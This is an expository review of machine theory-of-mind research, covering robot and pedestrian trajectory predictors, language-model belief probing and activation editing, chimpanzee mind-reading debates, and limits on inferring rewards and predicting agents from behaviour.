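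In *Visual behavior modelling for robotic theory of mind*, Chen, Vondrick and Lipson (2021) used a real robot that drove towards green circles, which stood for food. The observer was a neural network that received only images from an overhead camera. It had to produce a picture of the finished scene, with the robot's path as a dark smear and the eaten food gone. Across four kinds of behaviour, it was right 98.5% of the time, although for three of them its input already showed the first half of the path.

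The researchers' false-belief test used two pieces of food and a red box that could hide one piece from the robot. The robot always went to the nearest food in its line of sight. The observer could see everything from above.

| Training scenes | Correct when the nearest food was visible | Correct when it was hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest food always visible | 97.3% | 56.8% |
| Half visible, half hidden | 98.2% | 100% |

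The observer trained only on visible food did little better with hidden food than random guessing between the two pieces. Once it had seen examples of both, it made no mistakes with hidden food. But this is an easier test than Sally and Anne's, because the robot doesn't know about the hidden food, whereas Sally remembers where the marble used to be. The observer only had to learn that the robot goes to the nearest circle with no box in the way.

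ToMnet handled swaps that were absent from its training data, while the robot observer failed on scenes with hidden food until it was trained on examples. This is probably because limited sight affected the behaviour of ToMnet's agents throughout training, whereas nothing in the first set of robot scenes showed that the robot's view mattered.

### A direct comparison

To test whether explicit beliefs and desires help, researchers need to compare predictors that are otherwise as similar as possible. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison using simulated pedestrians.

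The pedestrians walk around a map with 24 destinations, four for each of six activities: attending class, eating, studying, socialising, exercising and resting at home. Each pedestrian has fixed preferences among the activities and among the four places for each one. It also has a belief about whether each destination is open. All 24 are open, so any belief that one is closed is false. For each trip, the simulator chooses an activity according to the pedestrian's preferences, then a place for it that the pedestrian believes is open, and finally a fairly short route. A pedestrian that wrongly thinks its favourite café is closed will go to another one, as the doctor did.

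The training data covered 2,040 trips by 15 pedestrians with eight patterns of belief. One pattern had no false beliefs, and in the others the pedestrian wrongly believed that three to five destinations were closed. The researchers kept two more patterns for testing, each with five false beliefs. These patterns were only partly new, since eight of their ten false beliefs also occurred in training, in different combinations.

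Doering and colleagues trained four networks to predict the destination:

- The path-only network received the current path so far.
- The history network also received ten earlier trips by the same pedestrian and its five most recent trips. Recent trips can hint at a change of belief, because a pedestrian who has stopped going to a favourite café may think it is closed.
- The labelled network received the same trips and also learned to output the pedestrian's preferences and beliefs, using the correct answers from the simulator. It didn't have to use these outputs when predicting the destination.
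- The bottleneck network had the same inputs and labels, but the part that predicted the destination received only the current path and the network's own estimates of the preferences and beliefs. Any information from other trips had to pass through those estimates.

Comparing the path-only and history networks shows what past trips contribute. Comparing the history and labelled networks isolates the effect of the labels, and comparing the labelled and bottleneck networks isolates the effect of forcing predictions through explicit beliefs and desires. During testing, all four networks received only trips as input.

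Doering and colleagues also tested an inverse planner. They named it after Bayesian theory of mind, but it has no belief variable, so it infers only goals. Its prior is how often the pedestrian has visited each destination, and it scores each step with a form of the Boltzmann rule. Because the simulated pedestrians do take fairly short routes, they treat its accuracy as an approximate upper limit.

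The table shows how often each predictor's first guess was correct with the two unfamiliar belief patterns. Random guessing would be right 4% of the time.

| Predictor | Familiar pedestrians, half the path | Familiar pedestrians, whole path | New pedestrians, half the path | New pedestrians, whole path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-only network | 25.8% | 42.5% | 27.5% | 43.8% |
| History network | 26.3% | 41.3% | 28.3% | 41.5% |
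| Labelled network | 28.5% | 43.6% | 28.8% | 44.9% |
| Bottleneck network | 34.4% | 51.9% | 38.0% | 55.9% |
| Inverse planner | 34.0% | 94.4% | 39.8% | 94.2% |

The labels improved accuracy a little, and forcing the prediction through explicit beliefs and desires improved it more. With the whole path visible, the bottleneck network was more accurate than the labelled network by about eight percentage points for familiar pedestrians and eleven for new ones.

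The scores for the whole path are a poor measure of prediction, though, because an observer could do very well just by looking at where the path ends. The networks couldn't easily do this, because they average information from every point on the path. Halfway along, the bottleneck network is still more accurate than the other networks and about as accurate as the inverse planner. The planner ignores beliefs that affect where the pedestrians go, so its accuracy isn't a strict upper limit at that stage.

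### Did the beliefs cause the improvement?

The researchers also trained a version of the bottleneck network without beliefs. On familiar belief patterns, its accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the full network's and was sometimes slightly higher. Removing desires instead of beliefs made the network much less accurate. The researchers did not repeat these tests on the unfamiliar patterns, where beliefs might have mattered more.

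Other results suggest that belief estimates also contributed little when pedestrians' beliefs were unfamiliar. For familiar pedestrians, the bottleneck network's lead over the labelled network was almost as large with familiar beliefs as with unfamiliar ones (4.8 points compared with 5.9 halfway along the path, and 7.6 compared with 8.3 at the end). The belief estimates can't explain the lead with familiar beliefs, because the network did equally well without them. The simplest explanation is that most of the lead with unfamiliar beliefs didn't come from belief estimates either.

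The bottleneck may help by simplifying the information from past trips. In the labelled network, the part that predicts the destination receives 128 numbers describing those trips, and with so little training data it could easily learn accidental patterns in them. In the bottleneck network, it receives only 48 numbers, one preference and one belief for each destination. Learning accidental patterns from past trips would also explain why the history network did slightly worse than the path-only network once the whole path was visible.

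The test of desires has a different problem. When the researchers removed the desire estimates, they also removed the ten earlier trips from which the network inferred them. The drop in accuracy therefore shows that a pedestrian's earlier trips help the network predict, but not that it needs an explicit variable for desires.

The bottleneck network's belief estimates were also poor. They were correct for 76% of destinations, but always answering "open" would have been correct for about 86%. F1 for the destinations that pedestrians thought were closed was 33%, while calling every destination closed would have scored about 24%. The task may be close to impossible with so little evidence, since five recent trips can cover at most five of the 24 destinations. A pedestrian that hasn't visited a destination lately may think it is closed or may not have wanted to go there.

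When the researchers made false beliefs more common, F1 rose to about 52%. Most of the rise comes from that change, because always predicting "closed" would now score about 46%. The researchers instead take the rise as evidence that the earlier problem was mainly a shortage of examples.

The bottleneck network's lead over the labelled network is also uncertain. In further runs on familiar belief patterns, with five random starting points for training instead of three, the labelled network was right 25% of the time and the bottleneck network 20%. With more false beliefs in the data, both scored about 30%. So Doering and colleagues do not claim that the bottleneck always makes predictions more accurate.

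### Asking what would happen if

According to Doering and colleagues, the main benefit of the bottleneck is that an observer can change one estimate, such as "canteen A is closed", leave the rest alone, and see how the predicted destination changes. Researchers call such a change an intervention. The labelled network can't be used this way, because changing its belief output doesn't affect the destination it predicts.

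The researchers first replaced a pedestrian's estimated preferences with those of someone who wanted a different activity. Halfway along the path, the total probability the network gave to that activity's destinations rose by about 0.15 when the new preferences were an average of the network's own estimates, and by 0.34 when they were divided equally among the activity's four places. The network therefore uses its desire estimates sensibly.

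Interventions on beliefs had much smaller effects. The researchers marked the pedestrian's real destination as closed and the other places for the same activity as open. The probability of the real destination fell by only 0.015 on average for familiar pedestrians and 0.024 for new ones. It should have fallen to zero, because the simulated pedestrians never go to a place they believe is closed. For familiar pedestrians, the drop was only borderline significant (p = 0.052) once the researchers allowed for repeated trips by the same individuals.

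They then made the same kinds of change in the simulator, let it choose a new destination, and checked whether the network predicted it. The network's first guess matched between 6% and 22% of the time, depending on the test. A perfect network wouldn't always match either, since the simulator chooses partly at random. The guesses matched most often when desires were changed. When false beliefs were rare, marking the original destination as closed did not reliably lower the probability the network gave it in this test.

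The bottleneck network has the variable needed to predict the doctor's return to canteen A, but its prediction would barely change if an observer corrected her belief. An inverse planner with a belief variable would fully update its prediction, because it would work out a new destination from the corrected belief. Doering and colleagues did not include such a planner in their comparison.

### Beliefs and desires in stories

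Language models have general knowledge about people, so explicit mental states might help them in a different way. Fei and Zhao (July 2026) tested this in *Mental World Modeling* with 448 short stories told in text, pictures or video. Each question asks which of six actions a character is most likely to take next. For example, if someone moves a woman's mug to a cabinet while she is looking away, she will probably look for it in its old place.

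The MENTIS system guides a language model through several steps. The model first describes the physical situation, any social rules that apply, and what each character believes, wants and feels. It then works out what the main character can see and know. For each of the six actions, it predicts how the physical situation and the characters' mental states would change. Finally, it scores each action on whether it fits the character's mental state, is physically possible and is socially appropriate, and a fixed rule selects the best one.

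Fei and Zhao ran MENTIS with eight models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. The table gives the average F1 scores, which here are close to the share of correct answers. Guessing would score about 17%.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Choosing from the actions without seeing the story | 31.3% |
| Answering directly | 63.3% |
| Reasoning first | 74.6% |
| Reasoning six times and taking the most common answer | 77.9% |
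| Writing free-form notes on the situation first | 80.3% |
| Describing physical and mental states in a fixed format first | 82.6% |
| MENTIS | 87.9% |
| MENTIS without mental states | 75.8% |
| MENTIS without physical states | 71.4% |
| People | 98.5% |

Fei and Zhao conclude that explicit mental states are necessary for predicting people's decisions. Removing these states from their system lowered scores by 12 points on average, and every model did worse. But without them, the system also did worse than the same models reasoning six times with no special structure. A system designed around mental states may work badly without them even if other systems don't need them.

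The ten-point advantage over repeated reasoning is therefore a better estimate of what MENTIS adds. Part of that advantage may come from other features of the system, such as predicting the consequences of each action. MENTIS probably also uses more computation, because it makes separate physical and mental predictions for all six actions. A model that reasons freely may well consider what the characters believe, so the comparison tests the effect of organising reasoning about minds as much as the effect of including it.

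The researchers also note that MENTIS helped most with stories about interactions between people. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it improved on direct answers by 26 points for these stories and by 14 for stories about objects and resources. Most of this difference disappears in the comparison with repeated reasoning, where the gains were 7.7 and 5.8 points. The advantage over repeated reasoning was smaller for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 7.1 points, than for the much older GPT-4.1, at 11.7.

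To find the remaining errors, Fei and Zhao replaced parts of GPT-5.6 Sol's work with the correct descriptions. Correcting its account of the initial situation raised its score from 90.7% to 93.5%, while correcting its predictions of each action's consequences instead raised it to 94.2%. Predicting consequences was therefore a slightly bigger problem than identifying beliefs and desires. These scores measure agreement with the answers the stories' creators considered correct, not with what real people did.

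### When a belief variable is useful

In some tasks, modelling beliefs adds little. In *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence*, Gurney (2026) criticises ASIST on these grounds. ASIST was a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that developed AI assistants with a theory of mind to advise search and rescue teams. Gurney argues that the teams could do well in its exercises without much social interaction, so the assistants' ability to reason about minds was largely redundant. The assistants still made useful contributions, but this doesn't show that they needed a theory of mind to do so.

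Gurney proposes that reasoning about another agent's mind is useful only if the two agents have different information, and that it becomes more valuable when the situation is complex, when there is no simpler way to work out what to do, or when one agent seems much more sophisticated than the other. Gurney has not yet tested this proposal, even in simulation. The marker experiment with the misinformed rescuer meets the main condition, because the researchers deliberately gave one player a different legend.

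Fei and Zhao set similar conditions. The agent must see the situation differently from the observer, its mental state must affect which action makes sense, and its actions must have a social meaning beyond their physical effects. They suggest that a simpler model may be enough if any of these is missing. The last condition seems too strict for prediction, since the doctor's walk to canteen B has no social meaning but still depends on her belief.

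The results from the simulated pedestrians suggest that the observer also needs some evidence of the belief besides the behaviour it is trying to predict. The notice in the lobby and the box blocking a robot's view are both evidence of this kind. In the food-truck experiment, the observers could see which trucks were visible to the student at every point. Doering and colleagues' network had to infer a pedestrian's beliefs from the places the pedestrian had recently visited, and mostly failed to do so.

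The gain in accuracy from modelling beliefs also depends on how often false beliefs change what agents do. If false beliefs affect one trip in twenty, knowing every belief perfectly can raise average accuracy by at most five percentage points, even if it corrects every mistake on those trips. Average accuracy can therefore hide a real advantage. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring the scenes with hidden food separately.

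A learned network can do without a belief variable if its training data includes enough similar cases, as the robot observer did after seeing examples with hidden food. Explicit beliefs help more in situations that the training data doesn't cover, but only if the designer has chosen the right ones. The only belief about a place that Doering and colleagues' network can represent is that it is closed. If the doctor avoided canteen A because she thought her boss was eating there, the network could at best represent her as thinking that A was closed. It would then wrongly predict that she would go back as soon as she learned that A was open.

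## Can a predictor represent beliefs without being built to?

ToMnet predicted how agents with false beliefs would move, although Rabinowitz and colleagues had given it no variable for beliefs. It may have developed such a variable during training, or it may have learned only that distant changes don't affect an agent's next move. Psychologists have argued over the same question about animals since 1978, when Premack and Woodruff asked whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind.

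### Reading behaviour or reading minds

In a test by Hare, Call and Tomasello, a low-ranking chimpanzee and a dominant one wait on opposite sides of a room while an experimenter hides food in one of two cups. The low-ranking chimpanzee gets a head start. It often goes for the food when it alone saw where the food was hidden, and less often when its rival was watching too, so it seems to understand what the rival knows.

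Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, argue that the result doesn't show this, because the chimpanzee may have learned only that dominant animals tend to go after food they were facing when someone hid it. They call a category such as "facing the food" a behavioural abstraction. A mind-reader needs this category too, because it can't see what the rival knows and has to infer it from where the rival was facing. But the category alone is enough to produce the right choice, so the choice isn't evidence that the chimpanzee also infers that the rival knows where the food is.

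Better controls don't solve the problem. Hare and his colleagues also let one dominant animal watch the food being hidden, then replaced it with another that hadn't. A chimpanzee that is bolder with the newcomer might understand that the newcomer doesn't know where the food is, or it might expect only animals that were present and facing the food to go after it. The basic effect is not in dispute. *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?* (Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli, 2002) used a related test with barriers and replicated the finding that low-ranking chimpanzees obtain more of the food their rival can't see.

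Povinelli and Vonk proposed a different kind of test. A chimpanzee tries on two buckets, a red one that leaves her in darkness and a blue one that she can see through. She then meets two people wearing these buckets and can beg for food from either. She has never watched anyone wearing a bucket, so she has no behavioural rule to apply. If she begs from the person in the blue bucket, she has presumably used her own experience to work out that this person can see her.

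Later experiments followed this design. In *Great apes use self experience to anticipate*, Kano et al. (2019) report that apes used their own past experience of what they could see to anticipate where a person with a false belief would go. Dogs failed a similar test, according to *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*. The ape result is the strongest evidence here for mind-reading, though a sceptic could still suggest that the apes followed a rule such as "anyone behind this barrier can find things on the other side".

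Halina (2015), in *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*, argues against the sceptics that a result still supports the original hypothesis even if someone can invent another explanation for it. She also argues that the experiments support mind-reading but not the rival explanations.

### One variable or many rules

The psychologist Andrew Whiten suggested another way to tell a behaviour-reader from a mind-reader. A behaviour-reader links each cue directly to each behaviour it predicts, while a mind-reader links all the cues to one intermediate variable, such as "knows where the food is", and that variable to all the behaviours. *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* describes this proposal as the nearest thing to a criterion that both sides might accept.

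Suppose four cues suggest that a rival knows where the food is: it watched the hiding, looked into the cup, heard the food drop, or has just eaten from the cup. Suppose also that a rival with this knowledge will do five things: go straight to the cup, glance at it, guard it, chase others away from it and stop searching elsewhere. Linking every cue directly to every behaviour takes 4 × 5 = 20 rules. Linking each cue to a single variable for whether the rival knows, and that variable to each behaviour, takes 4 + 5 = 9.

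| Cues | Behaviours | Separate rules | Links through one variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 20 |

In a typical experiment, with only two cues and two behaviours, the variable doesn't reduce the number of connections an animal needs. The reduction grows with the number of situations the animal can handle. The variable also helps when an animal discovers a fifth cue, because the animal then needs one new link instead of five new rules. An animal with the variable that has seen the new cue lead to guarding should therefore expect the other four behaviours immediately, whereas an animal without it should have to learn each one separately.

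*Standoff* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2024) turns the food competition into a test for neural networks, drawing on a version that Penn and Povinelli designed to control for superficial rules. An experimenter puts a large and a small treat into two of five boxes and may then move them, sometimes while a screen blocks the opponent's view. The network has to choose the best treat that the opponent won't take. The events can occur in 296 orders, but the opponent can have only a true belief, a false belief or no belief about each treat, which makes nine combinations. An observer that tracks where the opponent last saw each treat therefore needs only a few rules, rather than a separate one for each order.

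Networks with no built-in belief variable chose correctly at least 97% of the time on the kinds of task they had trained on. When they had trained on only some of the nine combinations, they did poorly on others. High accuracy on familiar tasks evidently didn't require a variable that would work in all nine combinations.

Povinelli and Vonk have a good reply to Whiten. They agree that chimpanzees have intermediate variables, but say that these could be behavioural abstractions. "Was facing the food" can connect many cues to many behaviours with as few rules as "knows where the food is". Counting an observer's rules can therefore show that it has an intermediate variable, but not what the variable stands for.

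The two readings also differ less as the predictions get harder. To predict where a misinformed rival will go, the observer has to remember where the rival last saw the food, not just that it was facing the food. The observer keeps this memory after the food moves, and uses it to predict the rival's behaviour but not to guide its own search. A sceptic can still describe the memory without mentioning minds, but it does most of what a belief variable does.

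### What counts as representing a belief?

For Dennett, a system has beliefs if attributing them to it reliably predicts what it does. This standard applies to an observer as well as to the agent it watches. If describing ToMnet as "expecting the agent to think that the blue object is still on the left" correctly predicted its output in many mazes, ToMnet would count as representing the agent's belief, whatever happens inside it. A system can also meet the standard only partly. The description of ToMnet would sometimes fail, because ToMnet gave some weight to swaps that were too far away for the agent to see.

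The philosophers Frank Ramsey and Gilbert Ryle are associated with the view that beliefs are dispositions to act. To believe that canteen A is closed is, roughly, to be disposed to do things like eat elsewhere and tell colleagues not to go. Jha and colleagues appeal to this view when they suggest that inferring an agent's program is equivalent to inferring its beliefs. If so, a behaviour-only predictor that correctly captured everything an agent was disposed to do would also capture its beliefs.

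But that condition is hard to meet. The program "walk to canteen B at noon" fits the doctor's behaviour whether she prefers B or wrongly thinks A is closed. To capture her false belief, the program would also have to specify what she would do if she heard that A is open. ROTE's programs will often leave out such responses because the agent has had no occasion to show them.

Other philosophers and cognitive scientists hold that an observer represents the doctor's belief only if it has an inner state that varies with what she believes and affects what it predicts she will do. The designer need not have planned or named this state. Accurate predictions are not enough, because a large collection of separate rules might produce them too. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar proposal, under which a state inside a language model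 counts as belief-like only if it is accurate, coherent and uniform, and the model uses it.

According to Dennett and the dispositional view, behaviour can in principle settle whether an observer represents beliefs. The causal view requires looking inside the observer, which is difficult with a chimpanzee but fairly easy with a neural network.

### Reading a belief off the activations

As a network processes an input, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. To look for a belief among them, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that takes some activations x and estimates whether a statement about the belief is true:

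P(statement is true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b))).

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b. If the probe is accurate on new examples, the activations contain information about the belief.

Decoding a belief from a network's activations doesn't show that the network uses that information. Suppose a network predicts the doctor's destination from video that also shows her reading the notice in the lobby. A probe might correctly decode her belief that canteen A is closed, because the activations encode that she stopped at the notice. But the network's prediction might depend only on which way she is walking.

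The probe may also be detecting something much simpler than a belief. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) re-examined a task that other researchers had used as evidence that language models can monitor conflicts between their own beliefs. A probe given only the initial numerical codes for the names in each question did at least as well as the models. These codes contain no information about the conflict, so the labels must have been largely predictable from the names.

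Causal editing is a stronger test. Researchers change a predictor's activations and check whether its output changes as it should if those activations represent the belief. Rabinowitz and colleagues replaced agents' character vectors in ToMnet with those of other agents, and its predictions got worse, which showed that it used the vectors. But the vectors describe an agent's general habits, so the edit didn't isolate a belief.

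### Editing beliefs in a language model

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) used both methods on Mistral-7B, a small language model. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. The researchers added a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" and trained probes to predict whether it was true and whether Noor believed it. They trained a separate pair of probes for each of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another.

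Many heads contained information about whether the statement was true. Most contained no information about what Noor believed, but the probes could identify her belief more than 80% of the time from one group of heads in the middle layers.

The researchers then shifted the activations of the most informative heads in various directions while the model answered two-option questions about characters' beliefs. The last column shows how often the model answered correctly for both versions of the same story.

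| Change to the activations | Character saw the change | Character missed the change | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Towards "the character believes this" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Away from "this is true" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| Towards "the character believes this, but it is false" | 85% | 66% | 58% |

The third row shows why probing isn't enough. The probes could read the character's belief from these heads, but pushing the activations in the direction the probes found had almost no effect. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model's stronger signal about the truth may have outweighed the change. Only a direction that separated the character's belief from the truth had a large effect.

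A push towards "believes something false" might simply make the model give the outdated answer more often. That can't fully explain the result for Mistral, because the share of stories for which it got both versions right nearly doubled. It may explain the result for a second model, DeepSeek-7B. DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 47% to 74% when the character had missed the change but fell from 73% to 63% when the character had seen it, and the share of stories for which it got both versions right rose by only one point, to 38%.

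The effect was also smaller for actions. The same kind of edit raised Mistral's accuracy from 30% to 41% when it predicted what a character with a false belief would do next.

An edit can also change more than its designers intended. In *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, Chulo and Joshi (2025) raised the accuracy of another small model, Gemma-3-4B, from 32.5% to 46.7% on stories from the same collection. Afterwards, activations linked to perceiving emotions were stronger and those linked to questioning were weaker. They conclude that emotional understanding produced the improvement, but the changes might equally be side effects. If each question had two options, as in Zhu and colleagues' tests, the improved model still did slightly worse than guessing.

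These belief signals are fragile too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that they become more reliable in larger models, but that irrelevant changes in wording can disrupt a model's representation of someone else's belief. The model's representation of the true situation is more stable.

### Following a belief through the network

Prakash and colleagues tried to trace each step a model takes to reach its answer. They mainly studied Llama-3-70B, using stories in which two characters each fill a container. In one story, Bob pours beer and then Carla pours coffee. When asked what Carla believes is in her container, the model answers "coffee". In a second story, Carla comes first and pours tea.

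The researchers ran the model on both stories and copied its activations at the end of the question from the second run into the first. Copying from a late layer changed the answer to "tea" in all 80 cases, so by that layer the activations contained the answer itself. Copying from certain middle layers changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The activations in those layers must have meant something like "the drink that came first", which is tea in the second story but beer in the first.

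The model therefore keeps track of who handled what by order of appearance and looks up the drink only at the end. It does something similar with what the characters can see. If Bob can't see Carla's actions, the correct answer about his belief is "unknown". But when the activations for the sentence about visibility were replaced with those from a story in which he can see her, the model named the drink instead.

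This is much stronger evidence than a probe provides, because the researchers predicted a specific and unlikely wrong answer before they made the edit. They also report finding the same mechanism in the collection of stories that Zhu and colleagues used. But their main experiments used only simple stories whose questions the model already answered correctly. In a separate study, the closely related Llama-3.1-70B got no questions right on stories chosen to be difficult, so the mechanism may handle only simple cases.

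### Beliefs, photographs and computer code

Even if an internal state affects a model's predictions, it may not be specifically about minds. In November 2026, Sahin, Webb and Frankland tested this in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, mainly with Qwen2.5-14B, a model from 2024. In one story, Alice sees a taco truck on Elm Avenue and drives away before its owner moves it to Juniper Lane. In a matching story, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before it moves, and the model is asked where the photograph shows it. A third task uses Python code. The command "b = a.copy()" stores a separate copy that stays the same when "a" changes, while "b = a" makes "b" change along with it. In all three tasks, the model has to work out whether a record is out of date, but only in the first is the record a person's belief.

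The researchers copied the output of each of the model's 1,920 attention heads, one at a time, from one version of a task to another. Some heads in the middle layers affected whether the model treated the record as out of date, and heads in later layers retrieved the answer. Mostly the same middle-layer heads had this effect in all three tasks. Across all heads, the sizes of the effects correlated at 0.90 between the belief and code tasks, 0.85 between the photograph and code tasks, and 0.76 between the belief and photograph tasks.

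They then measured how the activations of 22 of these heads differed between outdated and current records in one task, and added that difference to the activations in another task. The table shows how far this moved the model towards the alternative answer, compared with adding a difference measured in the same task.

| Difference measured in | Effect on belief stories | Effect on photograph stories | Effect on code |
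|---|---|---|---|
| Belief stories | 100% | 68% | 36% |
| Photograph stories | 111% | 100% | 39% |
| Code | 75% | 23% | 100% |

A signal measured in Python programs changed the model's answers about Alice's beliefs three quarters as much as a signal measured in belief stories did. Sahin and colleagues conclude that the model relies on a general mechanism for detecting that a record no longer matches the world. Transfer from belief stories to programs is weaker, perhaps partly because the team chose the 22 heads for their effect on belief stories. The close match between beliefs and photographs may have a simpler cause, since in both kinds of story the outdated answer is always the place mentioned first, a problem the code tasks don't have.

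These results partly support both sides of the chimpanzee dispute. The model has an intermediate variable of the kind Whiten described, and changing it changes the model's answer. But the variable seems to stand for "out of date" rather than "believes", much as Povinelli and Vonk suspected of chimpanzees. People may differ from the model in this respect. Sahin and colleagues cite brain-imaging studies in which one region responds much more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs, although researchers dispute how specialised that region is.

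A general mechanism could still represent Alice's belief if the model also tracks whose record is out of date. Prakash and colleagues found that Llama links each character to an object and its contents, which would be one way to do this. Sahin and colleagues did not test whether the model tracks whose record is outdated, because their questions never required it to distinguish one character's outdated belief from another's. They also don't rule out other mechanisms that handle only beliefs.

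All of these stories describe in words what each character saw or learned. An observer of trajectories has to infer this from walls, distances and lines of sight, and may not develop the same kind of variable. To test ToMnet in this way, researchers could compare its activations after swaps the agent saw and swaps it missed, then copy the activations from a missed swap into a case where the agent saw the swap. If those activations represent the agent's belief, ToMnet should start predicting that the agent will return to the object's old location.

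## How far does past behaviour settle what an agent will do in a new situation?

Suppose a complete record of a doctor's walks for a year shows her going to the laboratory at the east end of the corridor every morning. The hospital then moves the laboratory upstairs and tells her. She will take the stairs if she wants test results, but she will still walk east if she has been going for the coffee machine outside the old laboratory. The year's record fits both goals, and another year of the same walks wouldn't show which one she has.

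Limited training data caused some of the failures described earlier, such as ToMnet's errors with unfamiliar kinds of agent and the bottleneck network's poor handling of unfamiliar belief patterns. More data might fix those. Other limits remain even when the observer knows exactly what the agent does in every situation on record.

### Opposite goals, same behaviour

Behaviour depends jointly on what an agent wants, what it believes and how well it plans, so a change in one can cancel a change in another. An extreme case takes only two lines:

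- The doctor wants to reach the laboratory and always picks the best action for reaching it, so she walks to the laboratory.
- The doctor wants to avoid the laboratory and always picks the worst action for avoiding it, so she walks to the laboratory.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behaviour rules out no reward function unless the observer makes assumptions about the agent's planner. A planner is any function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. For every policy and every reward function, some planner returns that policy when given that reward function, because a planner can ignore its input and always return the same policy. This is true even if the observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly, so more data would not help.

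Preferring simpler explanations does little to rule out the second doctor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward. By that measure, she is hardly more complicated than the first doctor, since reversing the planner and the reward takes little more than two minus signs. Some nearly empty explanations are simpler still. In one, the agent wants nothing and its planner is a list of what it does in each situation. In another, the agent gets a reward of 1 for whatever action it takes and always chooses the largest immediate reward. Any explanation that reproduces the behaviour must contain enough information to generate it, so none can be much shorter than these.

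A realistic account of a person's goals and biases is probably much longer, though Armstrong and Mindermann offer this only as a conjecture. Their argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, because someone could design a language that makes any chosen explanation short.

Only some of the differences between these explanations affect prediction. The two doctors will behave alike in every building, because the reversed goals and reversed planning always cancel. An observer who only wants to predict where she is going can therefore ignore the difference until her planning improves, but anyone who wants to help her has to take it into account. The reward for recorded actions becomes a problem for prediction sooner, because it implies nothing about a staircase she has never had a reason to use.

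People often agree about what others want, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity. These "normative assumptions" are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. One example is the Boltzmann rule, which with a positive β assumes that an agent is more likely to take better actions, and so rules out the second doctor.

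### Different rewards for the same rational agent

Knowing how an agent plans isn't enough to identify its reward function. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several reward functions often fit equally well, even with unlimited data. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that, for agents that follow the Boltzmann rule, exactly two kinds of change to the reward leave the policy the same.

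The first is potential shaping:

new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ assigns any number to each state, s is the state before the action and s′ the state after it. Over a whole trajectory the added terms cancel, apart from an amount that depends only on the starting state, so every policy gains or loses the same total.

The second moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose a faulty lift takes the doctor to the second or third floor with equal probability, and staying put is worth 4 to her. She may value the second floor at 10 and the third at 0, or the reverse. The lift is worth 5 on average in both cases, so she uses it. If an engineer then makes it always stop at the third floor, she will keep using it only if she values that floor at 10.

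In the original environment this ambiguity is harmless, because all the rewards that fit the behaviour rank policies in the same order. But Skalse and Abate prove that this is no longer guaranteed if the transition probabilities change. The same is true if the discount factor changes, except in environments where actions make no difference. However small the change, some rewards that fit the old behaviour differ as much as possible in how they rank policies in the new environment.

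In the lift example, values of 1,000,005 for the second floor and −999,995 for the third also average 5. If the chance of the second floor falls from 50% to 49%, the lift is worth about −20,000. This is a worst case, and an observer can reasonably treat such huge, finely balanced values as very unlikely. Predictions after small changes may then be good, but they depend on the observer's prior as well as on the agent's behaviour.

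A wrong assumption about how the agent plans adds further errors. An observer who uses the Boltzmann rule with the wrong value of β still recovers the right ranking of policies, but any other mistake about the agent can make the ranking wrong. If the observer needs only the best policies and not the full ranking, it is enough that the agent gives the best actions the highest probability in every state. An observer who assumes perfect optimality can reach wrong conclusions if the agent departs from it at all.

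### Predicting a competent agent after a change

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, don't try to recover one true explanation. They ask which decisions an observer can rule out under every explanation that fits. Their observer has unlimited data on an AI system's decisions and the results, including the utility, a number between 0 and 1 for how well things turned out. They make two main assumptions:

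- The system is grounded. It acts as if it had a causal model, and for every decision this model gives the correct probabilities of what follows in the training environment. A causal model specifies how each variable depends on the others and on hidden factors, so it also predicts the effects of interventions.
- The system chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model.

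A grounded model can still be wrong about interventions nobody has tried, so two grounded systems can match on everything in training and differ afterwards.

The preference gap between decisions d and d* is the expected utility of d minus that of d*, according to the system's model of the new situation. If the gap is positive in every model that fits the data, the system won't choose d*. Bellot and colleagues call a system weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if only one decision remains.

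Their first theorem covers an intervention that fixes a variable Z at the value z. In the simplest case, outcomes are either good (utility 1) or bad (utility 0) and the system knows nothing else about the case. The observer can then rule out d* exactly when some other decision d satisfies

P(z and good | d) − [P(z and good | d*) + 1 − P(z | d*)] > 0.

The first term is the share of training cases under d in which Z already had the value z and the outcome was good. Fixing Z at z changes nothing in those cases. Where Z had some other value, nobody knows what would have happened at z. The formula takes the worst possibility for d, that all of these cases would turn out badly, and the best for d*, that all would turn out well.

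If the system also knows some context c, such as a patient's age, the lower limit for d becomes

(expected utility given c and z) × P(c, z) / (P(c, z) + 1 − P(z)),

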